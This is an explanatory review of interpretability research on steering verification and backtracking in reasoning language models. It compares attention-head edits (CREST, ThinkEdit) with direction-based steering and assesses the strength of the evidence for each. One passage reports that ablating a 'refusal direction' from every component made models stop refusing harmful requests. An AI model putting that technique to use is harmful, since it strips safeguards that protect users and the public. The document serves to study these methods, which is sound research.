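# Steering Verification and Backtracking in Language Models: Attention Heads or Geometric Directions?

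## What would it mean for a reasoning behaviour to sit in a component or in a direction?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The model often checks a result there, or gives up on a failed approach and tries another. Steering can make these steps more or less frequent without retraining the model. Researchers do this by editing the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes to produce each next word, while it is writing.

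Two families of steering methods edit different things. CREST changes the outputs of selected attention heads, small units that appear several to a layer throughout the network. Manifold Steering and its relatives change the network's whole internal state along one direction or within a small set of directions. The claim that checking sits in a few heads differs from the claim that it sits in a direction, and both can be true. Successfully steering a model by editing heads or a direction supports the corresponding claim less than one might expect.

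### What a reasoning model writes

*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of R1-style models, divides a model's output into a reasoning process and a final answer. Special markers usually enclose the reasoning, and blank lines separate its steps. Some steps contain words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often signal a turn in the argument. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five ordinary models with five reasoning models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models were smaller than R1, and DeepSeek had trained them to reproduce its reasoning. They wrote 27.6 sentences per response on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty or abandoned an approach.

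The usual list of reasoning behaviours comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. It has four entries: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (dropping an approach after finding an error), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into manageable parts) and backward chaining (working from the desired result back to the starting point). Gandhi and colleagues studied them in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. An invented chain of thought for the numbers 2, 5, 7 and 8 and the target 54 might run:

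| Step | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| "First I'll get close to 54 with two of the numbers, then correct with the other two." | Subgoal setting |
| "7 × 8 = 56 and 5 − 2 = 3, so I get 56 − 3 = 53." | None (plain calculation) |
| "Wait, let me compare that with the target. 53 is not 54." | Verification |
| "Starting from 7 × 8 doesn't work, so I'll drop it and look for another way in." | Backtracking |
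| "To finish on 54 by doubling, I need to make 27 from 5, 7 and 8." | Backward chaining |
| "5 × 7 − 8 = 27, and 2 × 27 = 54." | None (plain calculation) |

The borders between these labels are less firm than the table makes them look. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, includes labelling rules under which verification covers only the check itself; if the model finds a failure and changes course, the change is backtracking, and simply moving on to the next calculation is neither. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) has a looser wording, in which returning to an earlier stage to correct a mistake is already backtracking. A model that repairs a slip in its arithmetic and then carries on with the same plan would backtrack under the looser definition and not under the stricter one. Venhoff and colleagues work with a different list again, which includes backtracking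 but has no entry for verification. (The nearest thing on it is testing an idea on examples.)

CREST's labels are much coarser. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), who introduced CREST in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, call a step non-linear if it contains a keyword from a fixed list, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and linear otherwise. With those two keywords alone, only the third step in the Countdown example would count as non-linear, although four of the six show a behaviour on Gandhi and colleagues' list. Keywords can also miss behaviour that the model doesn't put into words. When Gandhi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, it at first wrote out its checks ("8*35 is 280 which is too high"). Later in training it tried one solution after another until one fitted, with no words of evaluation, although something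 like checking was still going on.

The behaviours seem useful, at least during training. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning; Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown more of the four behaviours from the start. When the researchers first trained Llama on sample solutions that displayed them, it caught up, even when the solutions were wrong. With filler samples of equal length, it reached only about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not explain the improvement.

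A finished model can also overthink, checking or deliberating in ways that lengthen the chain of thought without improving the answer. Yue and colleagues describe models that spend more than twenty steps on a problem that needs three. Anyone who wants to shorten such reasoning by editing activations needs to know where the behaviour sits, because that determines what else the edit will disturb. Someone building a monitoring system could use the same knowledge to choose which activations to watch for signs that a model is checking its work or changing its plan.

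### Inside one layer

Language models of this kind are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out representing the token, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Its value at a given layer is called the hidden state.

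Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads, of which each layer has several, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). In notation close to that of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell},$$

where $a_t^{\ell j}$ is the contribution of head $j$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the MLP.

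A head computes its contribution in three steps. It multiplies the hidden state of the current token, and of every token before it, by a matrix $W_V$, which yields a short "value" vector for each, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then averages these value vectors, with weights $A_{ti}$ that depend on how well each token $i$ matches what the head looks for at token $t$. (The head computes that match from two further vectors, a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each candidate.) The average is the head output, $z$. Finally an output matrix $W_O$ stretches $z$ to the full length of the residual stream, and the model adds the result. Leaving aside some rescaling and the treatment of word order,

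$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} A_{ti}\, W_V\, h_i^{\ell-1}, \qquad a_t = W_O\, z_t .$$

The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function $g$, and multiplies by a second matrix: $m = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$, where $x$ is the hidden state after that layer's heads have added their outputs. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token according to those scores.

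Only attention heads carry information from one token to another. They are a natural place to look for verification because, to compare 53 with 54, the model has to retrieve a target that may be hundreds of tokens back. Zhang and colleagues give much the same reason for searching among heads. But this is only a reason to look there first, since an MLP in a later layer could use what the head retrieved to produce the tendency to write "Wait".

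Components add their outputs to one shared vector, and later components receive only the sum. Two heads in different layers can add along the same direction, and a single head can add along many. So identifying the component behind a behaviour does not identify the direction, or vice versa.

### The basic tools

Most steering research uses a few simple operations. In the formulas, $a$ is any activation, whether a head output or a hidden state.

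A **linear probe** is a classifier that researchers train to predict a label from an activation:

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} a + b).$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. CREST fits one to every attention head and calls the heads with the most accurate probes cognitive heads.

A **steering vector** is a fixed vector $u$ that researchers add to an activation in order to change behaviour,

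$$a' = a + \alpha u,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ should produce more of the behaviour and a negative one less. The commonest way to find $u$ is the **difference in means**, the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{a \in D_+} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{a \in D_-} a .$$

Here $D_+$ is the set of activations from text that shows the behaviour, and $D_-$ is the set from text that does not. Text that clearly lacks the behaviour is often hard to find, and Venhoff and colleagues subtract the average over their whole dataset instead.

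**Directional ablation** removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction. With $\hat{u}$ as the steering vector scaled to length 1,

$$a' = a - (\hat{u}^{\top} a)\,\hat{u} .$$

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between adding a direction and ablating it. Suppose activations average (5, 4) on backtracking steps and (2, 4) on other steps. The difference in means is (3, 0), so $\hat{u}$ is (1, 0). If an activation is (3, 4), adding $2\hat{u}$ moves it to (5, 4), the backtracking average, while ablation moves it to (0, 4). Steps without backtracking average 2 along this direction, so ablation moves the activation to a value that is unusual for both kinds of step.

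The method can still be very effective. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who took the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions and removed that direction from the output of every component. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests.

**Principal component analysis** (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. For $N$ activations $a_k$ with average $\bar{a}$, one computes the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors $q_i$:

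$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (a_k - \bar{a})(a_k - \bar{a})^{\top}, \qquad C q_i = \lambda_i q_i .$$

The eigenvector with the largest $\lambda$ is the direction of greatest variation, the one with the next largest is the second, and so on. This form of PCA doesn't use labels, so its top direction could easily follow the topic of the text and have little to do with backtracking. It also doesn't determine which of the two opposite ways along that direction is positive. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering, describes a variant that applies PCA to differences between paired examples and flips the result if it points away from the examples with the wanted property.

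A **subspace** is the set of all combinations of a few directions. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are $k$ such directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then

$$P a = U U^{\top} a$$

is the part of the activation that lies inside the subspace, and $a - Pa$ is the rest. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) applies this to logical reasoning: the method projects the hidden state onto a subspace and adds a push along that projection, in proportion to the hidden state's length. Manifold Steering also restricts its edits to a low-dimensional subspace. A manifold is the more general notion, which allows the set of activations to curve.

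### The two claims

The localisation claim is that a behaviour depends on a small, identifiable set of components. For example, backtracking in a reasoning model might depend on about thirty of its several hundred attention heads. If so, editing those heads should change how often the model backtracks, while the same edit to thirty other heads should not.

The direction claim is that one or a few directions in activation space represent the behaviour, regardless of which components write them (add them to the residual stream). If this is true, editing the hidden state along the direction will change the behaviour, whichever components wrote the direction. An edit at layer 15 acts on everything that the first fifteen layers have added along it, whether through heads or MLPs. Later layers can write the direction again, which is a good reason to ablate it from every component, as Arditi and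 colleagues did. Venhoff and colleagues make this type of claim when they say that reasoning behaviours "are mediated by linear directions in the model's activation space".

The localisation claim and the direction claim both hold if a few heads do nearly all the writing along one direction. Only the direction claim holds if hundreds of heads and MLPs each contribute a little. Only the localisation claim holds if a few heads control backtracking but add quite different vectors in algebra and geometry problems, so no single direction covers the behaviour. Both claims could also be false. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the internal units that researchers use to explain model behaviour, points to features that a straight line describes badly. For instance, some models represent the days of the week in a circle.

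Mueller and colleagues also explain why the two claims call for different kinds of search. A model has a finite number of heads, so a researcher can test every one. But a head's output has many dimensions and nearly every head has several functions, so an edit aimed at backtracking may disturb the head's other functions. Directions can be more specific, but there are infinitely many of them, so the researcher has to derive a candidate from labelled examples or by optimisation. Any flaw in the labels then passes into the direction. For example, if passages are labelled "backtracking" only because they contain the word "Wait", the direction may represent the presence of that word instead of backtracking.

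### Four grades of evidence

Experiments on these claims differ a good deal in what they can support. It helps to sort them into four grades.

| Grade | For a set of heads | For a direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Readable | A probe on the head outputs predicts the behaviour | The amount of activation along the direction predicts the behaviour |
| 2. Editable | Editing the heads changes how often the behaviour occurs | Pushing the hidden state along the direction does so |
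| 3. Specific | The same edit to equally many comparable heads has little effect | An equally long push along an unrelated direction has little effect |
| 4. Necessary | Switching the heads off abolishes the behaviour | Ablating the direction abolishes it |

It is easy to read a behaviour from a model's activations with a probe, and doing so shows little by itself. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation and is not evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. An activation at the end of a step is bound to carry some trace of the words in that step, so a probe may just be detecting the word "Wait". A common safeguard is to train a second probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does.

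Editability is a question of cause and effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a frequent overstatement in which researchers show that intervening on some components changes the output, then present those components as the mechanism. Other routes through the network may have the same effect, and an intervention can change a behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a more demanding test of sufficiency, in which the behaviour must occur when only the component in question is active. In practice, the experimenter transplants that component's activation from a run with the relevant information into a run without it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Steering experiments seldom attempt this. They show that an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs when the rest of the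 network could already produce it.

Grade 3 tests whether any sufficiently rough edit would have had the same result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) looks for the internal use of a cue that demonstrably changes a model's decisions. In Qwen3-8B, swapping activations between runs had a statistically clear effect, but it missed the paper's threshold for specificity by one to two orders of magnitude. Much depends on how closely the control matches the edit being tested. Thirty heads from the earliest layers, or thirty with tiny outputs, are a poor control for thirty heads with large outputs near the top of the model. A random direction is a fair control only if the push along it is the same size.

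The last grade concerns necessity. Mueller and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would occur given the cause and would not occur without it. Steering a behaviour upwards can test only the first condition, and testing the second requires removal. When researchers switch off an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so an unchanged behaviour does not prove that the head had no part in it. The edit may also damage the model so badly that backtracking disappears along with coherent text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing an activation with zeros can take the network outside the range in which it normally operates, as happened to the activation at (0, 4) in the two-dimensional example. A convincing removal experiment therefore also has to show that the model can still solve problems that need no backtracking.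 If switching off thirty heads only halves the amount of backtracking, it has not abolished the behaviour, because something else in the network is producing the other half.

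## How does CREST find attention heads linked to verification and backtracking?

CREST first ranks a reasoning model's attention heads by how well each head's probe distinguishes non-linear steps from linear ones. It then edits the outputs of the top-ranked heads while the model writes. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model they study, give fairly good evidence that these edits change how many steps the model takes. The evidence that the chosen heads carry out verification or backtracking is much weaker, mainly because of how CREST labels the steps and which heads it uses for comparison.

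### From a chain of thought to a ranking of heads

To find these heads, CREST uses the model's own solutions to 500 maths problems. It splits each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines and labels the steps using ten keywords. CREST treats all ten keywords alike, so the grouping below is not its own.

| Usual function | Keywords |
| --- | --- |
| Checking | "Let me verify", "Let me make sure" |
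| Changing approach | "Alternatively", "another solution", "another approach", "another method", "think differently" |
| Could be either, or neither | "Wait", "hold on", "think again" |

(The published list has "think differenty". If the code has the same misspelling, that entry rarely matches anything.)

Zhang and colleagues then run the finished text back through the model and record every head's output at the blank line that closes each step. A head has access to the whole step by then, so they treat this vector as a summary of the step. Linear steps far outnumber non-linear ones, so they draw 1,000 of each, which means random guessing would be 50% accurate. They use 80% of this sample to train the probes, 10% to validate them and 10% to test them. Training minimises the squared difference between each probe's output and the label (1 for non-linear, 0 for linear).

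The 1.5B model has 28 layers of 12 heads, or 336 heads. The best probes exceed 85% accuracy. Most high-scoring heads are in the deeper layers, with some in the middle. When Zhang and colleagues repeat the procedure at randomly chosen tokens, accuracy stays close to chance. They also find high-scoring heads in five larger models.

An uninformative head is very unlikely to reach 85% by chance on 200 validation steps. But sampling error shifts a head's score by two or three percentage points in either direction, so the ranking of heads with similar scores is partly due to chance. This matters little for the top few heads but more for those near a cut-off.

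Zhang and colleagues leave unclear whether they calibrated CREST on the same problems they later used to evaluate it. They describe the calibration problems as 500 training examples from MATH-500, but MATH-500 is a test set with exactly 500 problems. The calibration problems probably came from the separate training portion of the MATH dataset, because the example folder for steering vectors is named "MATH_train" in the instructions that accompany the code, *CREST*. Any overlap would be a limited problem for the argument about heads, since calibration never uses the correct answers, but a more serious one for the reported accuracy on MATH-500.

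### Turning the heads up and down

For each head it intends to edit, CREST computes $v$, the average head output over all non-linear steps. In the first intervention experiment, Zhang and colleagues take the top 7% of heads, about 24 in the 1.5B model. After each blank line they change the output $x$ of each of these heads to

$$\hat{x} = x - \alpha v .$$

A positive $\alpha$ should suppress non-linear steps and a negative one should amplify them. (The finished method uses a rotation instead of this subtraction, and first filters $v$ with a low-rank projection.)

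The researchers illustrate the effect on one problem. The unedited model takes 17 steps, and its tenth begins with "alternatively". When they suppress non-linear reasoning after step 9, the model continues its line of argument and finishes in 12 steps. When they amplify it after step 10, just as the model has returned to linear reasoning, it takes 45 steps. All three versions reach the correct answer. On a second problem, the unedited model takes 31 steps, compared with 29 under suppression and 84 under amplification.

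The larger test uses 100 problems from MATH-500. Without intervention, the model takes 22.83 steps on average. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of non-linear steps changes with the strength of the edit. As a control, they edit the 7% of heads with the lowest probe accuracy in the same way, and the number of steps hardly changes. They conclude that cognitive heads exist and that editing them changes the model's cognitive behaviour.

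On the four grades of evidence, CREST provides a readable signal (grade 1), a working edit (grade 2) and a first attempt at a specificity test (grade 3). Three details of the edit make the result harder to interpret than it looks.

The vector $v$ is a plain average, not a difference in means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the difference in means was (3, 0), but CREST's vector would be (5, 4), the backtracking average. Subtracting it also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to backtracking because it is the same for both kinds of step. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes most of what a head normally outputs at the end of a step, so the experiment may partly measure the effect of suppressing 24 heads.

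The label describes the step that has just ended, while the edit is meant to influence the next one. A head whose activity indicates that a step contained a check doesn't necessarily affect whether another check follows. Its activity could still be related to later checks, for instance if checks tend to come in runs, but the probe's accuracy doesn't establish that.

Finally, a count of steps is a crude measure of behaviour, because a model that writes 45 steps instead of 17 may be checking more or may be repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues note that responses that hit the length limit typically contain repetition, with or without CREST. They don't report accuracy for the 100 problems at each strength, or have anyone read the extra steps.

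### What the keywords pick out

CREST's label is a single yes-or-no split, so it cannot separate verification from backtracking. Zhang and colleagues describe the step that begins with "alternatively" in their example as backward chaining, a third behaviour. A head can score highly on this mixed label while responding to only some of the behaviours it covers. If "Wait" accounted for 70% of the non-linear steps, a head that detected those steps and no others would still score 85% on a balanced sample. Separate probes for "Let me verify" and "another approach" would have been an easy first check. If they had picked out different heads, the case for specialised components would be much stronger.

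Keywords are also an unreliable guide to behaviour, as a transcript in *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B works out how many eggs a woman has left to sell after using 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking. One step begins "Wait, so she uses 3 eggs" and then adds 3 and 4 for the first time. CREST's rule would label this step non-linear, although it is ordinary calculation. Later the model redoes the whole problem with algebraic symbols and concludes that it "all checks out". The rule would miss this verification because it contains none of the ten keywords.

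Yan and colleagues measured how often this happens with a similar list of keywords ("wait", "let me check", "double-check" and "alternatively"). They used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to mark the steps at which reflection began in 1,000 of the Llama model's solutions. Qwen marked 2,899 (65%) of the 4,476 steps with a keyword, and another 2,018 of the 23,937 steps without a keyword. The keywords and Qwen agreed on 87.3% of all steps, only 4.6 percentage points more than if every step had been labelled "no reflection".

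These counts allow a rough comparison with CREST's probes. On a sample with equal numbers of keyword and non-keyword steps, a head that perfectly tracked the judge's idea of reflection would match the keyword label on 65% of the keyword steps and 92% of the others, or about 78% overall. CREST's best heads exceed 85%, so they agree with the keywords more often than such a head would.

The comparison is only suggestive because the models and keyword lists differ. The judge also marked only the first step of each stretch of reflection, so a "Wait" in the middle of one counted against the keywords. The judge may also be wrong. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) caution in *Inherited, Not Invented* that automated judges can reverse trends found by human labellers. Still, the figures give some reason to suspect that the very best heads respond to the wording.

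Kou and colleagues add to this suspicion by tracing where "wait" comes from. They examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, while "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on reasoning traces from other models started using it. Qwen2.5-32B almost never writes "wait", but DeepSeek's R1 distillation of it, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues steer, writes it 3.25 times per thousand tokens. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, also trained on reasoning traces, seldom uses "wait" and more often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps". With its current list, CREST would probably find few non-linear steps in that model's output, however often the model checked its work.

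"Wait" may still be meaningful in the models that use it. A test by Kou and colleagues could help identify heads linked to verification. They give a model the opening of a correct solution, or a copy with one arithmetic error inserted, and record whether a word such as "wait" appears within the next two sentences. Heads whose output differs between the two versions would be better candidates for verification than heads chosen by keyword, because the texts differ by an error rather than a stock phrase.

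### What the probes might be detecting

CREST's probes may only be detecting the word "Wait", and the check at random tokens doesn't rule this out. That check shows that the signal is stronger at the ends of steps than elsewhere. A model that summarises each step at its end should produce this pattern whether the summary records that the step checked something or only that it began with "Wait".

A direct test would take little extra work, since Zhang and colleagues already feed finished solutions back through the model. They could delete "Wait" and "Alternatively" from the text, run it again and check whether the same probes still detect the steps. They could also insert "Wait" into plain calculations and check whether the probes' output changes.

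A step's position in the solution is another possible cue. Models rarely check their work in the opening lines, so a head whose output varies with position could distinguish keyword steps from non-keyword steps better than chance. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which also studies attention heads in reasoning traces, acknowledges that a sentence's position confounds its head analysis. Sampling both kinds of steps from the same part of the solution would remove most of this cue from CREST.

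Even a probe that detects real verification may be reading activations that do not influence what the model does next. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that patching activations at a token in the answer fully restored a model's ability to detect errors, with the peak at layer 15. Probes could also decode information that predicted verification at two positions after the answer, but patching there had no effect at any layer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that a probe could detect signs of errors in the model's activations, but editing those activations did not make the reasoning more accurate. Asking the model to revise the answers that the probe flagged lowered accuracy by 3%.

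CREST provides stronger evidence than probing alone, because Zhang and colleagues also edit the heads and find that the number of steps changes. But they choose which heads to edit by probe accuracy, so they may include some that contribute nothing to the effect and miss influential heads whose probes are mediocre.

### The weakest heads are a lenient comparison

The control in the 100-problem test uses the heads whose outputs are least informative about the keywords. These heads are probably in earlier layers than the top 7%, and they may have smaller outputs. Because CREST subtracts a multiple of each head's own average output, a head with small outputs receives a small edit. If editing 24 such heads has no effect, that may be because the edits barely changed the model.

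A harder comparison would use heads picked at random from the same layers, with average outputs of similar length. If editing those heads also changed the number of steps, the probes would have added little. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, does part of this. For every number of heads it ablates, it also ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the selected sets, and it repeats the random draw five times. Repetition is important because a single draw can include a head that the whole model depends on.

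*The Validation Gap* (2025) also uses random heads as a control, and its subject is closer to verification. It looks for "consistency heads" that help small instruction-tuned models notice arithmetic errors. The experiment uses 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the first prompt of each pair, the final answer repeats a wrong intermediate result, and in the second, only the intermediate result is wrong. The experiment copies the consistency heads' attention pattern from the second prompt into the first and compares the effect with patching other heads. It also multiplies the copied pattern by more than three, so it tests what these heads can do when amplified rather more than it tests what they normally do. Still, the two prompts differ in where an error appears, which is a much cleaner contrast than the presence of "Wait".

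### Twenty-four heads or 128?

Zhang and colleagues describe the cognitive heads as a small subset. The number they edit grows as the paper proceeds:

| Stage | Share of heads | Heads in the 1.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-count experiment | 7% | about 24 |
| Selection in the description of CREST | 10% | about 34 |
| Best setting, used as the default | about 38% | about 128 |

They chose 38% by trying different shares in the 1.5B and 7B models on 2022 to 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. They also report CREST's results on these problems, among other test sets, so the setting had an advantage there. In its example for Qwen3-30B, the script published with the code edits 512 heads.

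It is hard to call 128 of 336 heads a small subset, but the figure doesn't refute localisation because the two experiments measure different things. The 24-head experiment subtracts a vector and counts steps, while the 128-head experiment uses the finished method and is tuned for the best combination of accuracy and brevity. Perhaps 24 heads account for most of the change in non-linear steps, and the others only improve the benchmark result. Or perhaps each head contributes a little, and many must be steered before the model's reasoning gets noticeably more efficient.

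Counting verification and backtracking steps while varying the number of edited heads would help decide between these possibilities. If the behaviour is concentrated in a few heads, the count should fall steeply at first and then level off. It would be just as important to repeat the test with heads added in random order, because a random 38% of heads would contain more than a third of the cognitive heads on average and might work nearly as well.

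The locations of the heads don't settle the matter either. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) finds heads in the same 1.5B model that attend strongly from the final answer back to the reasoning, mainly in layers 12 to 20, in the middle of the network. Yan and colleagues looked for heads in that model whose average outputs point along a "reflection direction", the difference in means between steps with and without their keywords. Those heads were sparse and concentrated in the deeper layers, as in CREST. The last layer had the largest projections, which Yan and colleagues suggest is because it directly controls the production of words such as "wait". Their study and CREST agree on depth, but both started from keywords, and one would expect heads that help choose a word to be near the output.

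### Choosing heads by what they write

CREST credits its head-editing approach to *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025), which targets overly short reasoning. Models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 sometimes answer after only a few lines, and these short answers are wrong surprisingly often. *ThinkEdit* selects heads by what they add to the residual stream, whereas CREST selects them by how well a probe can predict a label from their outputs.

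They begin with a direction. From the responses to 1,000 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, they take those with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and those with fewer than 100. For each layer they take the difference in means between the hidden states of the two groups, long minus short, as a "reasoning-length direction" $v$. They then compute each head's average contribution to the residual stream in the short responses, $\bar{C}$, and measure how far it points towards short reasoning:

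$$s = -\hat{v}^{\top}\bar{C} .$$

The highest scores belong to a small number of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues select the top 2%, which would be about seven heads in the 1.5B model, and change their output matrices permanently:

$$W_O \leftarrow (I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top})\,W_O .$$

(This is the original operation, written in the notation used earlier for a head.) After the edit, these heads can no longer write along the reasoning-length direction, but the rest of their output is unchanged. The edit amounts to directional ablation for a few heads and affects 0.1% of the model's parameters.

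On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.5% for the 14B model, from 82.3% to 89.0% for the 8B model and from 79.2% to 83.3% for the 1.5B model. The gains on harder problems were small, and the 1.5B model lost half a percentage point on the hardest MATH problems. Its largest gain was from 68.5% to 86.2% on elementary multiple-choice questions, but this was partly because the unedited model sometimes didn't follow the answer format.

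The changes in length were concentrated among the shortest responses. In the 8B model, the shortest 5% of GSM8K responses averaged 73 tokens of reasoning before the edit and 93 after. Average length over all responses rose by about 3.5% in the two larger models and fell by 6.7% in the smallest. This makes it unlikely that the heads simply set the length of all reasoning. They seem more likely to play a role in a particular terse style of answer, at least in the two larger models.

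ThinkEdit's selection rule finds a direction first and then identifies the heads that write along it, so even a perfect result would not separate the claim about heads from the claim about a direction. The rule also shares a weakness with CREST's vector. It scores each head using its average in short responses without subtracting its average in long ones. A head that pushes equally hard towards short reasoning in both would therefore rank high, although it could not explain why the responses differ in length.

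Sun and colleagues don't report comparing the selected heads with randomly chosen ones. Removing the same direction from a different 2% of heads, or from every head, would show how much the selection contributes. Reasoning length is also a different property from verification. In one example, the edited model revisits a mistaken count of handshakes and corrects it, while the original model carries its mistake through to the answer. Sun and colleagues don't measure how often such corrections occur.

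CREST and ThinkEdit both search only attention heads. This may leave out a good deal, because Yan and colleagues found that editing MLPs was also effective, and in their experiment more effective than editing attention. They steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from reflection on GSM8K by editing the outputs of its attention blocks, its MLPs, or both. The unsteered model used about 1,600 tokens per problem. At the strongest setting, editing attention alone reduced this to 1,161, editing the MLPs alone to 925, and editing both to 830. This doesn't prove that MLPs normally trigger reflection, because an MLP's output goes into the same residual stream as a head's. The vectors for the two components may also differ in size.

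### Switching heads off

A stronger test is to remove heads and see what the model can no longer do. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, did this in the 1.5B model that Zhang and colleagues studied. They used gradients to estimate which connections between components matter when a model begins a reasoning-style answer. They then identified "reasoning heads" that were active in the distilled model and inactive in the model from which DeepSeek had trained it. Finally, they set the outputs of about five to ten heads to zero. Their comparison groups were heads active only in the original model, and heads involved in answering trivia questions. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

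| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC (maths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, original-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
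| 7B, original-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues treat the drops in the 1.5B model as evidence for the reasoning heads, but the comparison groups make that hard to accept. Removing heads from the original model did more harm on two of the four tests, and removing the trivia heads reduced performance to zero. In the 7B model, removing the reasoning heads raised the score on three of the four tests. Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem, and some of these changes are probably noise. The drop to zero is not noise, and it shows why removal experiments need comparison groups. Someone who had removed only the trivia heads and tested only mathematics might have concluded that those heads were responsible for the model's mathematical reasoning.

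*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) has the better-controlled result. Switching off its selected heads generally reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of random ones. With the selected heads off, some models kept producing reasoning-like text without reaching the phrase "The answer is", while others mixed quantities from the prompt's worked examples into the question. With random heads off, the solution more often kept its structure, even when the answer was wrong. The paper attributes this to the selected heads being part of a distributed structure with several interacting functions, such as keeping the chain of thought on course. This supports some specialisation among heads for multi-step reasoning in general, but not for verification or backtracking specifically.

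Both removal studies measure accuracy, which can fall for many reasons other than the model checking its work less. Testing CREST's claim would require switching off the 24 top-ranked heads, counting how often the model still verifies and backtracks, and comparing that count with the counts after switching off several random sets of 24 heads from the same layers. Without that experiment, CREST's results support at most the claim that a modest set of heads can influence how long a model keeps reasoning, and perhaps how often it writes words such as "Wait".

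## What does rotating a hidden state do?

The final version of CREST removes the part of a head's output that lies along the steering vector, then rescales the rest to the original length. Zhang and colleagues call this a rotation, and it replaces the plain subtraction they used in their step-counting experiment. The edit is small when little of the output lies along the vector but drastic when most of it does. Drastic edits may be common, because CREST's vector is an average of the head's own outputs.

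### CREST's edit, step by step

Let $x$ be the output of one selected head at the blank line that ends a reasoning step, and let $\hat{v}$ be that head's steering vector, scaled to length 1. CREST computes

$$x_{\perp} = x - (\hat{v}^{\top}x)\,\hat{v}, \qquad x' = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert x_{\perp}\rVert}\,x_{\perp}.$$

The left-hand formula is directional ablation. It leaves $x_{\perp}$ at a right angle to the vector, because

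$$\hat{v}^{\top}x_{\perp} = \hat{v}^{\top}x - (\hat{v}^{\top}x)(\hat{v}^{\top}\hat{v}) = 0 .$$

The right-hand formula changes only the length, so $x'$ is also at a right angle to $\hat{v}$ and is as long as $x$ was.

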